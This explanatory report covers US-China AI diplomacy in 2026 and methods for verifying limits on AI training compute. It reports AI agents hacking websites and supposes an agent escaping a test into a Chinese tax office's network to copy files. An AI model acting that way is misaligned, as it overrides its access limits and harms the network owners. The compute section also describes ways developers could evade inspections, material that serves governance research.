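
Nobody had published a joint text on AI by then. That same week, on 19 November, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia did issue a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to discuss nuclear risks, as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They could easily have added a sentence on AI if all three had wanted one.

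The channel's status is also uncertain. The September announcements committed the two governments to establishing it, but in November The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism of unclear scope. The next chance to settle these questions is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

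### What human involvement would rule out

Bessent described the military commitment in two ways that would have different effects. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. A ban on AI making any military decision would forbid AI control of these guns, while a ban limited to major actions would probably allow it. The narrower ban is more realistic, but it lets each government decide what counts as major. A blockade or a large cyber attack can begin with many small actions, none of which looks like the start of a war.

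"Involved" is also a weak requirement. If software proposes 80 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one, the officer is involved in every decision but has only 45 seconds per target, which may be too little time to check any of them. A useful commitment would have to specify what the officer can see, how long the officer has and whether the system waits for an answer. Both armed forces would regard much of that information as secret, and an outsider inspecting a weapon cannot tell whether its software waits for approval.

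### An accident and a telephone call

Agreeing on an incident channel should be easier, because neither side has to give up a weapon or slow down a laboratory. The danger it is meant to reduce already exists. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

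Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of the test and into the network of a provincial tax office in China. With a working channel, events might go like this:

1. The tax office's staff notice an unknown program copying files. They disconnect the affected machines and call in national cybersecurity officials. The traffic comes from a rented server in Singapore, which could belong to a spy, a criminal or a company.
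2. The American company finds from its own records that the agent has left the test. It shuts the agent down and tells the American government.
3. An American official contacts a designated Chinese official. The message gives the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used, what it was trying to do and when the company stopped it.
4. Chinese investigators compare these details with the tax office's records. If they match, and the activity stopped when the Americans said it did, the explanation becomes more believable.
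5. The Americans help the tax office find any stolen passwords or leftover programs, and the company deletes the files its agent copied.

If a Chinese laboratory's agent entered an American government network, the same steps would apply with the countries' roles reversed. The second step is a weak point in both cases, because an official cannot report an accident that the company hasn't disclosed. Developers in California report serious incidents to the state rather than to the federal government, and China's rules exempt internal research. A channel between the governments will carry reports late or not at all unless each country also requires its developers to report quickly.

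The channel also needs staff on duty at all hours who understand the technical details and can reach the leadership. Bessent and He Lifeng, who have led the talks, are economic officials, and neither the Treasury nor a vice-premier's office is an obvious place to analyse a computer intrusion. China has not always answered American calls. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

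### Whether to believe the caller

A government caught spying would also have reason to blame a runaway AI agent. A call making that claim should therefore reassure the other side less the more often a guilty government would make the same call.

Say Chinese investigators initially think there is a 70% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They expect the Americans to call after 90% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack was deliberate once a call arrives is:

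(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 34%

If the Chinese think the Americans would call after 60% of deliberate attacks, the result is 61%, and the call achieves very little. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why step 4 matters. Lying is harder for a caller who hands over records the victim can check, and a government that has told the truth before will find it easier to convince people again.

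The channel also makes silence evidence of a deliberate attack. With the first set of numbers, the chance of a deliberate attack rises from 70% to about 95% if nobody calls. This gives an innocent government a strong reason to report accidents promptly. But it creates a new danger, because an innocent government that doesn't know one of its companies is responsible won't call, and will look more guilty.

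Secrecy limits what either side will disclose. The victim may not want to admit which systems the agent reached or how its staff detected the intrusion. The company may want to hide the flaw in its test, and its government may not want a rival to learn what an unreleased model can do. The first message can leave out all of these details, since times, addresses and confirmation that the agent has stopped would be enough to start with.

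Espionage causes a harder problem, because the United States and China both spy on each other's networks. If officials always admit when an intrusion was accidental, a refusal to answer suggests that it was deliberate. The two governments could reduce this problem by using the channel only for voluntary warnings, not for questions about intrusions that either side discovers. They would lose some information, but intelligence agencies would be less likely to oppose the arrangement.

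### Neither side has offered to slow down

An incident channel does not limit how quickly companies build more powerful models. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

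His position had softened by November, though less than the phrase "joint guardrails" suggests. He told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but admitted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. These statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to an understanding between two leaders. He had not proposed a limit on training or computing. At the 20 November briefing he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", which suggests he did not favour going slowly.

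Xi's language is more cautious, but he has not offered a slowdown either. In Washington he said that AI should always remain "under human control" and that the two countries should use their strengths rather than guard against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). The second remark was aimed at American chip controls. A country can promise to keep AI under human control while building data centres as fast as possible, and China has kept its target of a sixfold increase in computing by 2030.

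Trump's September claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was may therefore have been fairly accurate about speed. A Chinese limit would be hard to justify at home while Chinese developers are behind, because it could make the American lead permanent. The American government, by contrast, worries that a limit would let China catch up. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

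### China's proposals for the rest of the world

China has been much more willing than the United States to discuss international rules. Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its thirteen points call for a larger role for the United Nations, common technical standards and help for developing countries. The point on safety proposes shared testing methods, emergency response and exchanges of information about threats. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit.

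China has pursued the same aims through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia and India. Xi announced a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation in 2024. In July 2025 the group's leaders issued a statement supporting open-source cooperation and a central role for the United Nations. Xi again called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

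One can read these proposals as a genuine offer of cooperation. AI accidents can cross borders, and most countries have no frontier developers and little say over those elsewhere. A United Nations forum would give them more say. Open-weight models let a university in Kenya or Brazil study AI without paying an American company. The proposals on testing and emergency response also resemble what China has begun to do at home, so they are not just rhetoric for foreign audiences.

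China's international proposals on AI are also a way to gain influence. An organisation in Shanghai would give China a large part in choosing its staff and agenda. Technical standards based on Chinese practice and wider use of Chinese open-weight models would help Chinese companies sell abroad. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI while it talks to Washington. Countries that depend on Chinese technology will also have more reason to support China's complaints about export controls.

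Both readings can be true, and the United States has similarly mixed aims. Trump's AI Action Plan, published three days before China's, is meant both to promote exports of American AI systems and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Unlike China, the United States rejects the multilateral forum itself. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A broad agreement is therefore unlikely at the G20 summit in Miami, although the two presidents could still make one of their own.

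China's proposals so far contain little on safety. Most of the 2025 plan concerns development, access and standards, and none of it requires a Chinese laboratory to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay its release. Support for open source also conflicts with the aim of human control, since nobody can recall published weights. China could make a stronger case by first applying the proposed tests to its own unreleased models and publishing the results. Critics would find it much harder to argue that China only wanted influence if it asked other countries to accept rules that its own developers already followed.

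### The chip rule before the summit

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the Shenzhen meeting, a day after the United States issued its November rule on renting AI chips. The Treasury helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore leading both the effort to cooperate with China on AI risk and the effort to deny China computing power.

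This did not stop the meeting. Xi had gone to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and the Chinese readout did not mention chips. Chinese leaders apparently thought they had more to gain from good relations with Trump than from a public quarrel. Trump also put off tougher limits on chips because of the talks, telling reporters that he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there", as quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

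Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal. Chinese officials could see Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick fighting over chip policy and did not know whom they could talk to. They might also suspect that questions about testing or computing were meant to find out how well the controls were working. A similar problem arose in Geneva in 2024, when China used a meeting about safety to protest against restrictions.

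Yet the competition is also one reason for the talks, since two friendly governments would not need a special channel to explain that a computer intrusion was an accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump is more willing to allow talks because he is confident in the American lead. Chan still considers anything like an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Cui Fan, a professor at a university in Beijing, says the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. If Cui is right, China has a reason to accept a hotline, which helps both sides equally, and to resist any rule that would preserve the American lead.

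Competition between China and the United States has encouraged agreements about accidents but obstructed agreements about the technology itself. Even the agreements about accidents are fragile. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a few days after a new Congress meets, and Congress is considering tighter controls on chipmaking machines. China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over an unrelated dispute and could do the same with AI talks. The AI talks would be more likely to survive if technical staff ran them from day to day, instead of the officials who negotiate tariffs and write the chip rules.

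## How limits on AI computing could be verified

Neither China nor the United States has offered to limit how much computing its developers use. If they agreed on a limit, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it, because a government that holds back alone may fall behind its rival without removing the danger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states' ability to reach such agreements may depend on whether they can tell who is complying.

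Most proposals would limit the total number of operations a developer may use to train one model, but the suggested ceilings vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals. One sets the ceiling at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, while the other four do not specify a number. The lowest ceiling comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce it by tracking AI chips.

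The number of computing operations is only a rough guide to danger, but it is easier to check than most alternatives. Algorithms and training data are hard to track because they fit on a hard drive, and electricity has many other uses. AI chips are specialised, and a frontier training run occupies thousands of them for months, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The chips' supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them.

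### Registers, records and random inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early scheme that later proposals build on. It would work like this:

1. Inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to its owner and enter its serial number in a register.
2. Software built into the chip pauses it at random moments and copies the part of the AI model in its memory. The chip keeps a "hash" of the copy, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the model.
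3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, check that the owner still has them and hasn't tampered with them, and read the fingerprints.
5. The developer has to produce a training record that explains each fingerprint. Inspectors repeat a few short segments of the run to test the record, then compare the run with the limit.

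Random inspection is effective because inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. A chip picked at random then has about a 3.8% chance of holding a fingerprint from that run. The chance that *n* inspections all miss it is 0.962^*n*, which falls to 10% at about 60 inspections. Five inspections a month would therefore give a 90% chance of catching the developer over the year. Smaller runs require far more inspections, with 771 a year for a run of about 10^25 operations and 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3. These figures apply only to runs at least twice the limit.

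The register can show where a chip is and who owns it, but not what the owner does with it, so the scheme depends on the training records. A dishonest developer might forge a record, or report a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. To prevent the second trick, Shavit proposes that every run start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce. Forgery has no proven solution, and Baker and colleagues still listed it as unsolved in 2025. Repeating a segment of training never gives exactly the same result, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a forger could exploit.

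Chips bought before the register existed are another gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the remaining chips, but that about a million might stay unaccounted for. A buyer could also add to this hidden stock through smugglers and front companies.

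### Finding undeclared sites

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is often visible from above. At 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, this equipment typically includes rows of cooling towers or large chillers beside a building that would normally be too small to need them. At 1 megawatt, it looks like the cooling equipment of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

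Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a government hid one underground or inside a factory, they could not rule out a site with the computing power of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

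Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too. A foreign government also can't normally see the records without the power company's cooperation.

Power readings are more informative in a data centre where inspectors already know what the machines are. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested several ways to disguise a training run. The best one escaped notice about one time in seven after a day, and it took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

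### A run of 10^26 operations on Chinese chips

Take a training run of 10^26 operations on Huawei's Ascend 910C, a run that two of the four proposed ceilings would forbid. Huawei's slides give 300 petaflops for a system of 384 chips, or about 780 trillion operations a second each. Assume that the developer gets 35% of that speed in practice and wants to finish in 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds:

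- operations per chip: 780 trillion × 0.35 × 7.776 million ≈ 2.12 × 10^21
- chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (2.12 × 10^21) ≈ 47,000

The power figure is less certain because the inputs are rough. If Nvidia's 72-chip system draws 2.17 kilowatts per chip and the 384-chip Ascend system draws four times as much in total, each Ascend chip needs about 1.6 kilowatts and the run needs 77 megawatts. The true figure could easily be 70 megawatts.

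Either figure is far above the 10 megawatts at which satellites start to miss things. The Ascend's inefficiency helps inspectors here, since the same job on H100s would give off about half as much heat. But a developer has several ways to make each site smaller:

| Change to the run | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47,000 | 77 MW |
| It lasts a year | 11,600 | 19 MW |
| It lasts a year and uses two sites | 5,800 | 9 MW |
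| It uses ten sites | 4,700 | 8 MW |
| Better algorithms need 90% fewer operations | 4,700 | 8 MW |

A year is a long delay in a race, and splitting a training run across ten sites requires fast connections and more staff who might reveal it. But if Chinese tests of training across 2,000 kilometres hold up at this scale, splitting a run may slow it only slightly.

Random inspections are better than satellites at detecting long or scattered runs. Shavit calculates that stretching out a run improves the developer's chance of avoiding detection by less than 5%, because inspectors have more time to find one of the chips. Scattering the chips makes no difference if they are all in the register. The run in the example would use about 1.4% of China's official intelligent computing capacity for September 2026. If the register were complete and the chips about equally powerful, inspecting 160 chips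 at random would give a 90% chance of picking at least one used in the run.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they could let the developer get the same abilities from a run under the limit. Governments could lower the limit, but at 10^24 operations the 90-day run needs only about 470 chips and less than a megawatt. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a particular ability out of reach forever. Verification could still give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before they spread.

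### Devices and witnesses

Inspectors cannot watch every chip, so Baker and colleagues also consider devices that would do some of the watching.

| Device | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which program the chip ran and what model it produced | Owners can tamper with the chip, and many design flaws are permanent |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared job | The best versions need redesigned network equipment |
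| Sensors for power, heat or electromagnetic signals | Large amounts of undeclared computing | A small job can hide within the margin of error |

Features built into the chip would reveal the most, but their security record is poor. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technology. Replacing four million H100s because of a serious flaw would cost about $120 billion for the chips alone. Engineers could instead add sensors to existing chips, though precise measurements might require one sensor per chip.

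People are another source of evidence. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and any secret project of that size risks a leak. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so they could start sooner than most verification devices. They would probably work less well in China, where an employee who spoke to foreign inspectors could face punishment much harsher than dismissal. Baker and colleagues note that American AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers too.

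### When each country makes its own chips

Counting chips at the factory is simplest when TSMC makes nearly all of them. As Huawei turns to Chinese suppliers, American companies know less about China's hardware. The November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres to identify their Chinese users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it provides no information about Huawei chips inside China. American controls that push Chinese companies towards Huawei therefore also make a future limit on computing harder to verify.

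Outside estimates of production are far too imprecise to replace a register. Even a 5% error in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be 75,000 chips, more than the run in the example needs.

Inspectors would have to count chips inside Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex, so the difficulty is getting inspectors inside. Inspectors at SMIC might also learn its yields, which American export-control officials would like to know.

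Each side would also distrust the other's devices. China has already accused Nvidia of putting back doors in the H20, and it would be just as suspicious of an American logging feature, while American inspectors would have as much reason to doubt logs from a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues suggest using separate monitoring devices that are as simple as possible, with a published design that both countries have examined. Each country could take apart a random sample to look for hidden parts.

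Repeating part of a training run is harder too, because inspectors may not trust the Huawei chips they need for an exact repeat. Imitating those chips on other hardware could require about 10,000 times as much computing. The developer could instead rewrite the program for the inspectors' own chips, and the inspectors could check that the results were close to the originals.

### Would central planning help?

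China's planners may be able to declare the country's data centres more completely than most governments could, because a state platform already monitors most of the official capacity. In the United States, private companies own most of the large clusters, so the government would probably need a new reporting law. China's advantage is inferred from how its network works, and the verification studies do not report it. Baker and colleagues come closest, suggesting that a host government could notice violations on its own territory before foreign inspectors did, and should have to report them.

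The platform would still have to record what the chips are doing and fully cover the private companies that train frontier models. Local officials also have reason to overstate their computing capacity, so inspectors could end up searching for chips that never existed.

Central control would also make cheating easier, because the government could tell the builder, the power company and the telecoms operator to keep quiet about a site. Chinese institutions have kept exascale machines out of the public rankings for years. An American company would find it harder to hide a large data centre from local planners, shareholders and journalists, although a secret government project might manage it. China's declarations could therefore be harder for the other side to believe than America's, even if they were more complete.

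### Military secrets, stolen models and inference

Both countries' armed forces use advanced computing, and neither would welcome foreign inspectors. Yet if an agreement exempted all military sites, those sites would be the obvious place for forbidden computing. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American publication on strategy, stronger checks may expose valuable information, while weaker ones leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more.

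Rivals have accepted some exposure before. Under the START nuclear treaties, Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping the same limits. An AI agreement could also exempt a small number of military chips. The run in the example would take more than two years on 5,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Developers would worry most about their models' weights, since a rival who copied them would get the benefit of the training for almost nothing. Shavit proposes doing the sensitive checks in a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre cut off from the internet, as do Baker and colleagues. The inspectors would provide the machines, and the developer would control the building and everything that left it. A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit of information, far too little to leak the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which fill about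 two terabytes at 16 bits each. Bribery or a hidden transmitter could still defeat these precautions, but developers already face similar risks in their own data centres.

A third objection is that most AI chips can both train models and run them, which is called inference. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, warns that governments would need a way to test the claim that a data centre does only inference. One option is to limit the speed of the links between its chips, because large training runs need fast links. Another is to check its power readings. However, the distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear, because developers now train models partly by having them write many answers and rewarding the good ones, and much of that work is inference.

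None of these checks would deal with a dangerous model that already exists, because others can copy its weights unseen.

Some objections are about trust more than technique. Critics of engagement cite Beijing's record of evasiveness in arms control, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. On the Chinese side, Dong complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions largely set the standards for judging whether American companies' models are safe. A limit on the number of computing operations would leave less room for such judgement, though the two countries would still have to agree on the number.

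### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem with uranium. It can't just ban centrifuges, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or, if they run longer and in a different arrangement, material for a bomb. Instead, the agency compares countries' declarations with what its inspectors and cameras find, and it checks the design of buildings for hidden rooms and pipes. Proposals for verifying limits on AI computing borrow all of these methods.

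An AI inspectorate might also need a staff similar in size to the IAEA's. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. But he assumed ten million chips, and the world already has twice as many, so the number of inspectors would roughly double if his other assumptions hold. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of its own inspections, and an AI inspectorate would probably depend on those agencies too.

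The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker in two respects. First, uranium leaves physical traces that inspectors can sample, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other if its logs are missing. Second, the United States and China are recognised nuclear powers, so neither has had to open its weapons programme to the IAEA. A limit on AI computing would require both to accept checks that the nuclear system imposes mainly on other countries.

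The United States and China could test verification methods before agreeing on any limit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, with officials and companies taking part. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the American government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could begin by attaching the same jointly designed sensor to a few racks of Nvidia chips in the United States and Huawei chips in China. Shavit favors starting early because the sooner new chips include the necessary security features, the fewer unmonitored chips inspectors will have to find later.
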